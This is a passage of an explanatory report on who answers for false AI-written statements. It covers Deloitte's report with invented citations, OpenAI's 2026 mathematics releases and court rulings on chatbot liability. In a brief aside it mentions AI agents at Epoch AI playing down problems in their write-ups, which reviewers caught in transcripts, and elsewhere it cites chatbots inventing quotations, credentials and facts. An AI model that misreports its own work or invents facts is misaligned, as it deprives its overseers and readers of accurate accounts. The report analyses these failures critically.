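- It gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney and, according to the journalist's enquiry, used the article to support a point about software design that it did not make.

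Five days later the journalist sent more. The report attributed a quotation to a judge in Amato, a leading case on robodebt, the government's earlier scheme for automated welfare debts. According to the quotation, officials needed evidence before deciding that someone owed a debt. The report cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs, and misspelled the judge's name. In three places it also gave the case the reference number of an unrelated migration case.

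Deloitte apologized to the department promptly but described the errors as poorly transcribed citations, although they included an invented quotation. On 2 September it told a different department, Finance, that its staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarize a legal case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had agreed only to AI tools for analysing computer code. In a letter of 8 September, which the department has also released, its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, complained that Deloitte had never told the department that AI had caused the errors. She noted that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. She asked for a publishable statement of the corrections and the return of the final payment of A$97,587.11.

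Deloitte reviewed the report under its chief risk officer and sent a new version on 26 September. The department put it online on Friday 3 October, before a long weekend in much of Australia and six weeks after the journalist's first enquiry. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, found that more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes had been deleted. The invented quotation had also been removed.

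The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations says on its web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) that the new version addresses "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". The note does not mention AI or the rewritten summary of a court case, or identify any of the errors. Deloitte's letter to the department was more specific, but Deloitte marked it confidential.

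The new report disclosed one way Deloitte had used AI, but not the use that had probably contributed to the errors. According to Deloitte's letter, the added passage recorded the tools that the department had approved for the technical part of the review. Deloitte listed corrections to the citations and the legal summary in the same letter, but did not mention that its staff had also used AI for those tasks. The disclosure could therefore mislead readers about the cause of the errors, even though it was accurate.

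The passage may have misled Rudge, who took it as a confession, "albeit buried in the methodology section", and argued that nobody could trust the recommendations because an AI system had done the core analysis. Deloitte and the department maintained that the findings were unaffected. The released letters partly support them, since the known errors probably came from a task other than the core analysis. But the misused article is a reason to doubt that every error was a formatting error, and the letters do not show how well anyone checked the AI analysis of the code.

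Deloitte repaid about 22% of the contract's value, CFO Dive reports. On 14 October its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, signed an apology to the head of the department. In the letter, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It did not mention AI or identify who should have done the review, but a named person had accepted responsibility on the firm's behalf.

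### How the responses compare

| Case | Who raised the errors | Time to act | What the organization did | Explanation of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | The paper's author | Several weeks | Corrected the number, then deleted the Q&A | None; called it a completed test |
| Bloomberg | Not reported | Days, for two tariff summaries | Removed or corrected summaries and posted notices, some of them vague | None; said 99% met its standards |
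| Amazon | Viewers, then the press | 18 days after a viewer's post | Removed the recap | None |
| Ajinomoto | The public | Not reported | Apologized | Said it had edited the picture with AI |
| Deloitte | An academic, through a journalist | Six weeks | Replaced the report, with a vague public note | Told government departments about AI use and missed reviews |

Outsiders pointed out the errors in four of the five cases, but that proportion overstates how often organizations miss their own mistakes. If a laboratory's chemist catches "12% longer" before publication, newspapers have no incident to report. The cases are better evidence of how organizations respond once an error is public.

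Most of the organizations removed the faulty material, but few told readers exactly what had been wrong. Removal protects new readers and is a reasonable first step, particularly when an organization needs time to check the facts. But it doesn't help people who have already read the text, and it makes the error harder for others to trace. A researcher who had dismissed the Montebello paper because of the Q&A's false figure of "three measurements" would find no notice of the mistake after Elsevier deleted the Q&A. She would have to check the paper, which she had little reason to do.

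None of the organizations publicly explained who was supposed to compare the AI account with its source and why that had not happened. Gorton's letter comes closest, with one sentence about review. Without such an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether an organization has fixed its process or only removed the example that attracted complaints.

The department got its explanation because it had a contract, a final payment to reclaim and officials who could insist on answers. Individual buyers have some of the same power. In January 2026 People's Posts and Telecommunications Press, a Chinese publisher, withdrew a photography book with faulty AI-generated images from sale and offered refunds, according to OECD's *Publisher Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Photography Book* (2026). Williams-Hoffman had no comparable remedy when the false account damaged her work, because she had not bought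 anything from Elsevier and so could not seek a refund.

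## What did OpenAI's 2026 mathematics releases show?

In August and October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts containing proofs that its AI systems had found. Few of the proofs turned out to be wrong. The main disputes were about questions that a proof-checking program cannot answer, such as whether the ideas were new and who deserved credit for them. OpenAI dealt with errors in the mathematics faster and more openly than Elsevier or Amazon had dealt with their own errors.

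### The ten results of August

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. The announcement, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, lists these:

| Subject | What the model proved |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | Tighter limits on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space |
| Codes | Exponentially better limits on the size of binary codes, with similar results for spherical ones |
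| Sofic groups | Some groups exist that simpler groups cannot approximate in a particular way |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | The conjecture is false: certain groups are not uniquely determined by their von Neumann algebras |
| Arithmetic circuits | Higher minimum costs for computing the permanent, a quantity defined for a square grid of numbers |
| Quantum games | The chance of winning many copies of a two-player game at once falls exponentially |
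| Closest vector problem | Even rough answers to this question about lattices, which matters for cryptography, are hard to compute |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The largest possible volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it |
| Ramsey numbers | The multicolour triangle numbers grow faster than exponentially |
| Extremal graph theory | Answers to two problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős |

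The manuscripts total 249 pages, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, noze's commentary on the release. OpenAI also published a computer-checkable version of each proof and the model's account of how it reached each solution.

Readers disagreed about what the results cost. OpenAI wrote that the total number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. noze took this to cover all ten results, which is the natural reading. In a blog post, the software developer Willison (2026) took it as the cost of each one. Willison also noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them.

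### Which texts did people write?

OpenAI was fairly specific about who had produced each text, and less specific about who had checked it.

| Text | Who produced it, according to OpenAI | Who takes responsibility for its correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical arguments | The model | OpenAI |
| Manuscripts | People, working with the model | OpenAI |
| Computer-checkable proofs | The model, with some help from people | OpenAI |
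| Narrations of the model's thinking | The model | Not stated |

The manuscripts were therefore not unedited AI accounts, although the model produced the mathematics in them. The announcement later attracted much of the criticism, and OpenAI did not say whether a person or a model wrote it.

The narrations are the closest thing in the release to an unedited AI account. Willison describes a PDF in which the model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from its reasoning traces, the text it produced while working on the problems. OpenAI did not publish the traces, so outsiders could not check the reconstruction against them. OpenAI did not state in its announcement whether anyone there had checked it.

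This gap matters because a narration can be false even if the proof is correct. Suppose a model found its central idea in an old paper and then claimed to have discovered it. The proof would still hold, and OpenAI's statement about correctness would still be true, but the mathematician who wrote the paper would have a legitimate complaint.

### The claim of no progress for a decade

OpenAI said in the announcement that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Within days, mathematicians disputed this in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

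Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University objected to the sphere-packing manuscript because it presented as new a crucial argument that he and a collaborator had published in 2016. He said that OpenAI was deliberately "running roughshod over the work of others" and that the pattern pointed to research misconduct.

Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, complained instead about the publicity, which he attributed to a "big PR machine" trying to sound impressive. The key step in the proof about sofic groups combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and he thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit those papers in the manuscript. The magazine's headline attributes the misconduct charge to "experts", but Miller is the only person in the article who makes it.

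Most readers would take "no progress" in OpenAI's sentence about sofic groups to mean that mathematicians were stuck, and the two papers are good evidence that they were not. OpenAI could defend the sentence as literally true, because the words "on the main result" limit the claim and nobody had exhibited a non-sofic group before, however much the tools had improved. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, did praise the new proof as "creative and at the same time elementary".

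OpenAI then changed the wording. Scientific American considered the new version more accurate, and apparently quotes it when describing each result as resolving or advancing a "long-standing open problem", a phrase that allows for earlier work. The magazine does not mention a notice explaining the change, and it is unclear whether OpenAI told returning readers about it. OpenAI does mark some changes, such as the dated update about a waiting list that it put at the top of *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) on 10 August. Scientific American added a dated note to its own article about misspelling Miller's first name.

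An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that the company took responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. The company planned small updates to the paper that week. Neither critic had said the proofs were wrong. The statement about standards is more relevant to their complaints than the one about correctness, because human mathematicians also have to credit the ideas they use.

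OpenAI had already heard this criticism. In May its model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A comment under Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a mathematician who worried that the paper did not properly cite closely related ideas in the literature.

People at OpenAI had also overstated the novelty of GPT-5's results in claims that no AI system drafted. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Weil had misunderstood the word "open" on a website run by Thomas Bloom, who explained that it meant only that he himself did not know of a solution. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, the model had found existing papers that contained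 the answers. Weil deleted his post, and OpenAI researchers deleted or revised theirs and acknowledged the mistake.

Weil's mistake is a useful comparison because an AI label would not have helped. The model had done a useful literature search, and Weil described it as original mathematics. Someone who knew the field could have caught the error by asking Bloom what "open" meant.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

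OpenAI's checkable proofs are in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author, human or machine, writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean's exact notation, then writes the proof in much smaller steps than mathematicians normally use. Lean checks that every step follows from the ones before it. An author who cannot prove a step can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean will assume the step is true, so a complete proof must contain no "sorry".

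OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs like its submissions is hard to establish without expert review. Lean can replace most of that review. If it accepts a complete proof, the formal statement is true, which is much better than asking readers to trust a fluent argument. Anyone with a computer can repeat the check.

An editor still has to compare the formal statement with the advertised one. For example, a company might announce a new packing limit "in every dimension" when the theorem in its Lean file covers only dimensions above 1,000. Lean would accept the proof, but the announcement would claim more than was proved. Or the theorem might be about objects with two properties that no object can have at once, in which case it would be true only because no such objects exist. Someone who knows the subject has to read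 the definitions to catch either problem.

That comparison can be short. One of the October results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), an independent review of that release, notes that the formal statement is nine lines long. It uses the definition of the function from Mathlib, the standard Lean library, so there is little room to prove something else by accident. A theorem that needs pages of new definitions would take much longer to compare.

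Checking novelty and credit also requires a person, or at least a literature search. The newsletter writer mvidmar, of The AI Architect, points out that Lean verified every step of the ten August proofs but could not check whether someone else had already written the arguments. Miller's 2016 argument would pass Lean's check with or without a citation.

Lean also does not check whether a result is important. It would accept a valid proof of 2 + 2 = 4 or of a theorem about the zeta function, so a press office could still overstate the importance of a verified result.

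### Hundreds of manuscripts in October

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI put the average computing effort at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service, but did not say whether anyone had read each manuscript before publication.

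The releases included some of the strongest mathematical results of the year. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edge of the region where the remaining ones could lie. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, said of one proof in the release that if a human had done it, "it would be an instant Fields Medal".

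Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solutions to special cases for another 27%. "Progress on 372 problems" is easy to misread as "372 problems solved", and they make this mistake once in their own summary, where they say the model solved 372.

OpenAI also supplied the figure that Willison had said was missing in August. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made publishable progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this number, since it makes the release look a little less impressive.

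Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. When they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For the other 58%, readers had to depend on the written arguments.

On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and replacing an obsolete citation. Lean would not have accepted the faulty argument, so the withdrawn manuscripts presumably had no complete formal proof.

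Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of 0.4%, but one day was too short to measure how many errors there were. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch he suspected there would be more. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research at this level.

The more unusual risk comes from publishing many connected papers together, which gives others no chance to find a mistake in one paper before another builds on it. For example, another manuscript in the release settles whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, and its proof relies on two new results from the same batch.

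OpenAI handled the sign error well. It recorded the withdrawals and repairs in a public change history, and each withdrawn manuscript carries a notice explaining the gap in the proof, so even someone who read it on the first day could find out what had failed. This is much closer to a correction than Amazon's silent removal of its Fallout recap or Bloomberg's reference to an unspecified "inaccuracy". According to the Chinese financial news report *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (金融界, 2026), a company spokesperson said OpenAI welcomed scrutiny, would withdraw papers it could not fix, and saw this as an iterative process like that of other research manuscripts.

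But correcting errors quickly does not replace checking for them first. The employee in the battery case could also have called the post a first draft and promised to fix it. Mathematicians who read preprints expect errors and know how to look for them, while people who read about a "solved" problem in the news usually do not.

### Summaries and reasoning traces

Only ten of the October results came with the prompts that produced them, and those ten also came with accounts of the model's attempts. OpenAI's announcement accurately called these accounts "summaries of the model's reasoning". Leech and colleagues consider OpenAI's other label for them, "reasoning traces", spurious because the texts are compressed summaries.

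A trace would let a reader check for dead ends, repeated attempts and any papers the model mentioned while it worked, whereas a summary includes only what its writer kept. Epoch AI's reviewers, for example, needed the working transcripts to catch what its agents had played down in their write-ups.

OpenAI had a practical reason to summarize. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, far more text than most people would read. A short guide to that material is useful, provided it has the right name. If OpenAI also published the traces for those ten results, anyone who doubted a summary could search them. (Publishing raw model text has problems of its own.)

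### Objections and commitments

Some mathematicians objected to the release as a whole. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), which launched in September, asks members to pledge publicly not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated texts. The day after the October release, it issued the *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), which calls the publication of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" rather than scholarship and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. 金融界 reports that Fields Medalist Terence Tao reposted the statement, though this doesn't necessarily mean he agrees with all of it.

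Most of this objection would apply even if every manuscript were flawless, because the association wants mathematics to centre on human understanding. But its point about volume is relevant to accountability. A mathematician who checked one manuscript each working day would need almost three years to finish all 722. By publishing them together, OpenAI left much of that work to people who had not asked for it.

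The association also accused OpenAI of borrowing legitimacy from its advisers. OpenAI had announced that it drew on recommendations from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent body at the Institute for Advanced Study, when deciding how to release the results. According to the association, the group began its initial advice by saying that leading AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models at all. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI may have followed the group's advice on publishing but rejected its advice on testing. In the announcement, OpenAI defended such testing as a way to develop better tools for scientists but did not mention that its advisers had objected.

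OpenAI had promised in that announcement to improve citations and explanations in future releases and to fund workshops on major AI results. It changed its method on 26 October, when it published three more discoveries, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes how the company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organized groups to understand the results and advised on how to release each one. An AI account needs knowledgeable readers like these, but how much they can protect the public depends on whether they can delay a release or only help to explain it.

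In the same announcement, OpenAI described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". This is reasonable as a warning that nobody has fully understood the work. But a manuscript that announces the solution of an open problem includes a claim of novelty, unlike a measurement in a data file. If "raw data" came to mean that readers had to find the missing citations themselves, it would weaken the responsibility OpenAI accepted in August, when it promised to meet the standards expected of human mathematicians.

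On November 15, OpenAI started a science blog and promised in *Our new blog for science* to cover how to check AI-assisted work and where methods fall short. The next day, in *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, it offered free ChatGPT access to as many as 200,000 researchers. Wider access could help mathematicians look for errors and earlier sources, but it does not let them examine the internal model behind the October results, which researchers had criticized OpenAI for keeping secret. Anyone can recheck a Lean proof without that model, but only OpenAI can confirm how many problems the model failed to solve, or that the average result took three hours.

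## Who is legally answerable for a false statement that an AI wrote?

The organization that published the statement is usually answerable, just as if an employee had written it. Courts and tribunals in Canada and Germany have ruled this way in at least five cases since 2024. In all five, software put the statement online without anyone reading it first. None of the cases concerned a press release or research summary, but an organization would probably find a false statement in one of those harder to defend, because it could have read the text before publication.

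If the organization is answerable, one court may make it compensate a reader who lost money, while another may only order it to stop making the claim.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for grieving relatives. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the lower fare six days later. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

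The dispute went to a body in British Columbia that decides small claims. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. It did, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own policy page contradicted it.
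- Air Canada made the statement negligently. Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
- The reliance caused a loss. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

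The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to the correct policy. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another, or to check one against the other. On this reasoning, a link to the technical report would not excuse the battery laboratory's "12% longer" claim, and Elsevier's links to its sources would have been a weak defence.

Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The damages should have been C$670.88, because the decision contains two addition errors of C$10, both in the airline's favour.)

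The ruling carries less legal weight than its fame suggests. In a message to a mailing list for lawyers, Hedley (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024) called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024) sees it as a small step from earlier law, which already made people liable for their pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked and relied on contract terms it never showed the tribunal. It remains an open question whether a well-drafted disclaimer in those terms would have protected the airline.

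Many readers would have no claim because they suffered no loss. A manufacturer that bought the battery coating because of the post might have a claim, but a student who repeated the figure in an essay would not. This kind of claim also would not have helped Madison Williams-Hoffman, whose paper Elsevier's Q&A misdescribed, because she never relied on the false number.

### The German rulings

German courts can order an organization to stop making a false statement without proof that it was at fault or that anyone lost money. In February 2024 the Regional Court of Kiel ruled against a business-information portal whose software had wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. *SR Legal Monitor Q4 2024* (2024) lists the case under "incorrectly programmed AI". The portal could not avoid liability by saying that no person was involved, because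 it had chosen to use the software.

In September 2025 the Regional Court of Hamburg applied similar reasoning to Grok, the xAI chatbot that replies to users on the social network X. Grok had written that a large share of the campaign group Campact's money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state funding, directly or indirectly, and xAI offered no evidence to the contrary. The court's order, *Unterlassungsanspruch* (LG Hamburg, 2025), holds that xAI made the statements its own by presenting them on its account, even though an AI wrote them. The court thought users would take the posts as factual, especially because Grok described its statements as based on facts. The order was a preliminary injunction with brief reasoning, as Hogan Lovells' short summary, *Campact v. XAI*, also reflects.

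The fullest ruling on an organization's statements about itself came from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in May 2026. A cosmetic clinic's chatbot had told a user that its two managing directors, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both were doctors, but neither had a specialist qualification. In two further answers, the chatbot gave them specialist titles that do not exist, and it ended all three answers by offering an appointment. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued under unfair-competition law and won on every point.

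| The clinic's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| The chatbot worked autonomously, and no person decided on its answers. | The clinic chose to use the chatbot and could control it, as its easy repair showed. |
| An outside firm trained it on website texts that contained no false claims. | The clinic answers for its contractor, and accurate source material does not excuse a false answer. |
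| The clinic could not have foreseen the error. | Patients were likely to ask about qualifications, and the chatbot might obviously invent an answer. |
| Readers know that AI makes mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles. | There is no such general knowledge, and many people trust machines more than humans. |

Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a law firm's commentary, reduces the main reasoning to the two conditions that the organization is responsible for the tool and has enough influence over it. A laboratory that asks an AI system for a blog post easily meets both, because it chooses the prompt and can change every word before publication.

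The clinic had switched the chatbot off as soon as it received the complaint, then added an instruction and a filter for the word "specialist". This did not end the case, because German law normally also requires a signed promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the claim, and the clinic refused to sign one. Each culpable breach of the court's order can now bring a fine of up to €250,000. Quietly deleting a false AI account, as Elsevier and Amazon did, might therefore not satisfy a German court.

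DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reads the Hamm and Air Canada rulings as early signs that judges will treat chatbot statements like statements on ordinary web pages. The Hamm judgment could still change because the court allowed an appeal, and CMS's *Germany* notes that the court raised new legal questions.

Later that month the Regional Court of Munich I held that an AI Overview was Google's own statement, not a list of search results (LG München I, 2026). When users searched for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam", a combination Google's autocomplete had suggested, the overview answered "yes" and described dubious practices. It had confused two Munich publishers with what DW calls "genuinely shady companies". None of the linked pages connected the publishers to those companies.

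Google argued that readers could follow the links and knew they should not trust AI blindly. The Munich court accepted that this might be true but held Google liable anyway. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which has to be accurate for people who read no further. This reasoning is stronger than that of the Hamm court, which cited no evidence for its claim that people trust machines. However, the Munich court noted that the text contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so it did not have to decide what a prominent warning would have changed. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, Google also uses the label "experimental" to protect itself legally.

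Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* points out that search engines have always organized information automatically, which makes it hard to distinguish organizing information from making a statement. This difficulty does not arise when a laboratory describes its own coating, because the laboratory cannot claim to be passing on a third party's words.

### Who "makes" a statement to investors?

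If the battery laboratory belonged to a company listed in the United States, investors could also sue over the false claim. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, prohibits making an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the maker of a statement is whoever has "ultimate authority" over it, including its content and whether and how to communicate it. A mutual fund had issued prospectuses suggesting that it would discourage market timing, a kind of rapid trading that can harm long-term investors. Shareholders in the parent company of the fund's adviser sued the parent and the adviser, whose staff had helped prepare the prospectuses. The Court held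 that the fund, a separate legal entity, had ultimate authority over the prospectuses. It compared the adviser to a speechwriter, who drafts a speech that someone else decides to give.

An AI system that drafts an investor release is in the same position as a speechwriter. The company makes the statement because it decides whether to issue the release, and an executive who approves the release and is quoted in it may also count as making the statement. Labeling the text as AI-written would not transfer the company's authority over the release to the software or its provider. EU law uses a related idea, editorial responsibility, in its disclosure rules.

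An employee can commit fraud by knowingly spreading a false statement that someone else made. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the Supreme Court held an investment banker liable for emailing investors claims that his boss had supplied and that he knew were false. An employee who forwards a false AI draft in good faith is in a very different position, because they don't know it is false.

### What if nobody read it?

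An investor suing under Rule 10b-5 must prove scienter, which means an intent to deceive or, in the lower federal courts, recklessness. A common definition of recklessness is an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading investors, when that danger is so obvious that the defendant must have been aware of it.

In the battery case, the chemist knew about the 45 °C result but did not have the post, and the communications officer had the post but did not know about the result. Many federal courts look for a guilty state of mind in at least one responsible person and will not combine what several people knew to establish one. So in a private fraud suit, a company where nobody read the release could be in a better position than one whose finance director noticed the error and allowed it to be published.

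But the advantage is limited. If staff knew that the system had previously turned test results into product claims, publishing another unread release would look much more like recklessness. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, can bring some cases for negligence in the sale of securities. If the claim appears in the registration statement for a share offering, investors can recover from the issuing company without proving fault.

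### The safe harbour for forecasts

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 includes a safe harbour that gives listed companies some protection when investors sue over forecasts, such as "We expect the coating to extend the life of commercial batteries by 12%." The safe harbour does not cover claims about the present, such as "Our coating makes batteries last 12% longer."

A company can qualify for the protection by identifying the statement as forward-looking and adding meaningful cautionary language, which must identify important factors that could make the actual result materially different. "Actual results may vary" is not enough, and neither would be "an AI system wrote this release and it may contain errors," because investors could not learn from either what might go wrong with the coating. A useful warning might read, "In our tests the coating had no effect at 45 °C,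 and batteries in electric cars can reach that temperature."

A warning can also fail if it presents a known problem as a mere possibility. In *In re Harman International* (2015), a federal appeals court held that cautionary language is not meaningful if it is misleading in light of historical fact. "Performance could depend on temperature" would be a poor warning from a laboratory that had already measured the difference. An AI system given only the favourable results could easily write that sentence, and a lawyer who had not seen page 31 of the technical report might approve it.

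The safe harbour also protects a forecast that lacks a good warning if investors cannot prove that the person who made it actually knew it was false or misleading. For a company's forecast, they must prove that an executive officer who made or approved it had that knowledge. A forecast that no executive read may therefore have more protection than one that was carefully reviewed. The safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits, so it does not stop the SEC from acting, and it does not cover initial public offerings.

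### Can the organization pass the blame along?

The provider of the AI system is an obvious party to sue, but its contract usually makes the customer responsible for checking the output. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for example, required users to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. In 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI began advertising indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's legal costs. These were mainly for copyright claims, so a laboratory sued over "12% longer" could not expect an indemnity to cover its costs.

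Warnings to users also helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl had the actual complaint, soon established that the summary was wrong and never published it. The judge ruled for OpenAI on several independent grounds:

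- No reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact, given the warnings about errors and the chatbot's own statements that it could not open the document.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, whether the test was negligence or the stricter standard for public figures.
- Walters had suffered no harm for which he could recover damages.

The battery laboratory could not make much use of this decision, even though it seems to favor disclaimers. The laboratory's employee, like Riehl, received the provider's warnings and had the source document, but the people who read the post had neither. The warnings told the employee to check the draft before publishing it, so they strengthen the case against the laboratory.

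An AI provider may find it harder to rely on Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for information supplied by others. Spill's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany Allowing Liability Against Google AI* argues that Congress did not extend this immunity to companies that create new messages themselves. If an AI system makes an accusation that appears nowhere in its sources, the person accused may have no other author to sue.

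Errors by an employee or an agency are closer comparisons for the AI's error. In most common-law systems, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, so the laboratory could discipline the employee but would still be liable to injured customers. If a public relations agency had written the post, the laboratory would still have published it. The laboratory might recover some of its losses from the agency, depending on who had promised to check the facts, as the Australian government recovered part of the fee it paid Deloitte.

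Distributors are usually less answerable for a false statement than the institution that issued it. EurekAlert, a science news service run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, tells readers that it is not responsible for the accuracy of releases that contributing institutions post. This disclaimer is reasonable because it leaves responsibility with an institution that has the facts and whose name is on the release. In the United States, Section 230 also protects online distributors that carry other people's text. A distributor whose own AI tool rewrites a release has a weaker claim to be only a carrier, particularly if the tool introduces an error.

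### Is there a responsibility gap?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias made the classic argument that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what a machine does. He reasoned that people are responsible for a machine's actions only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. A machine that learns from experience may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or prevent. Blaming them would then be unjust, but the machine cannot take responsibility either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

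The premise about prediction fits language models well, since neither the laboratory's employee nor the provider could have known that the draft would open with "12% longer". But neither had to predict the sentence, because it was on the screen before anyone published it. The relevant human act was publishing without checking, which the laboratory fully controlled.

The Hamm court reasoned similarly in a harder case. A chatbot answers in seconds, so nobody can approve each reply, but the court held that the clinic had willingly deployed the system that way. Bloomberg's automated summaries fall between the chatbot and the battery post. Bloomberg may publish too many for an editor to check each one first, but it decides how many to publish and how.

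A narrower gap may remain when an AI agent does the work as well as the writing, since the only record of a failed run may be in a transcript that nobody reads. It would be unfair to blame a chemist who checked the post against every available report and missed the failure. The company could still owe a correction to readers and compensation to a customer, because it chose the arrangement and benefits from it. The law can impose such duties without finding anyone at fault, as it does for defective products in many countries.

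The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite problem, that people find someone to blame too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure in an automated system, protecting the system and the organization behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and its pilots, used to relying on automation, lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although the design of the automation had contributed to them.

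In the battery case, the likely crumple zone is the employee who sent the draft on. He was careless, but he did not set the publication schedule, and nobody had told him that checking was his job. Naming him as the responsible reviewer after the error would appear to settle the matter without changing how the next post reaches the website. Bloomberg's journalists faced a similar risk if they were right that they could not stop faulty summaries. It is fair to hold a reviewer answerable for an AI account only if they have access to the evidence, enough time to read it and the power to refuse publication.

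## How does advertising law treat AI-written claims about products and research?

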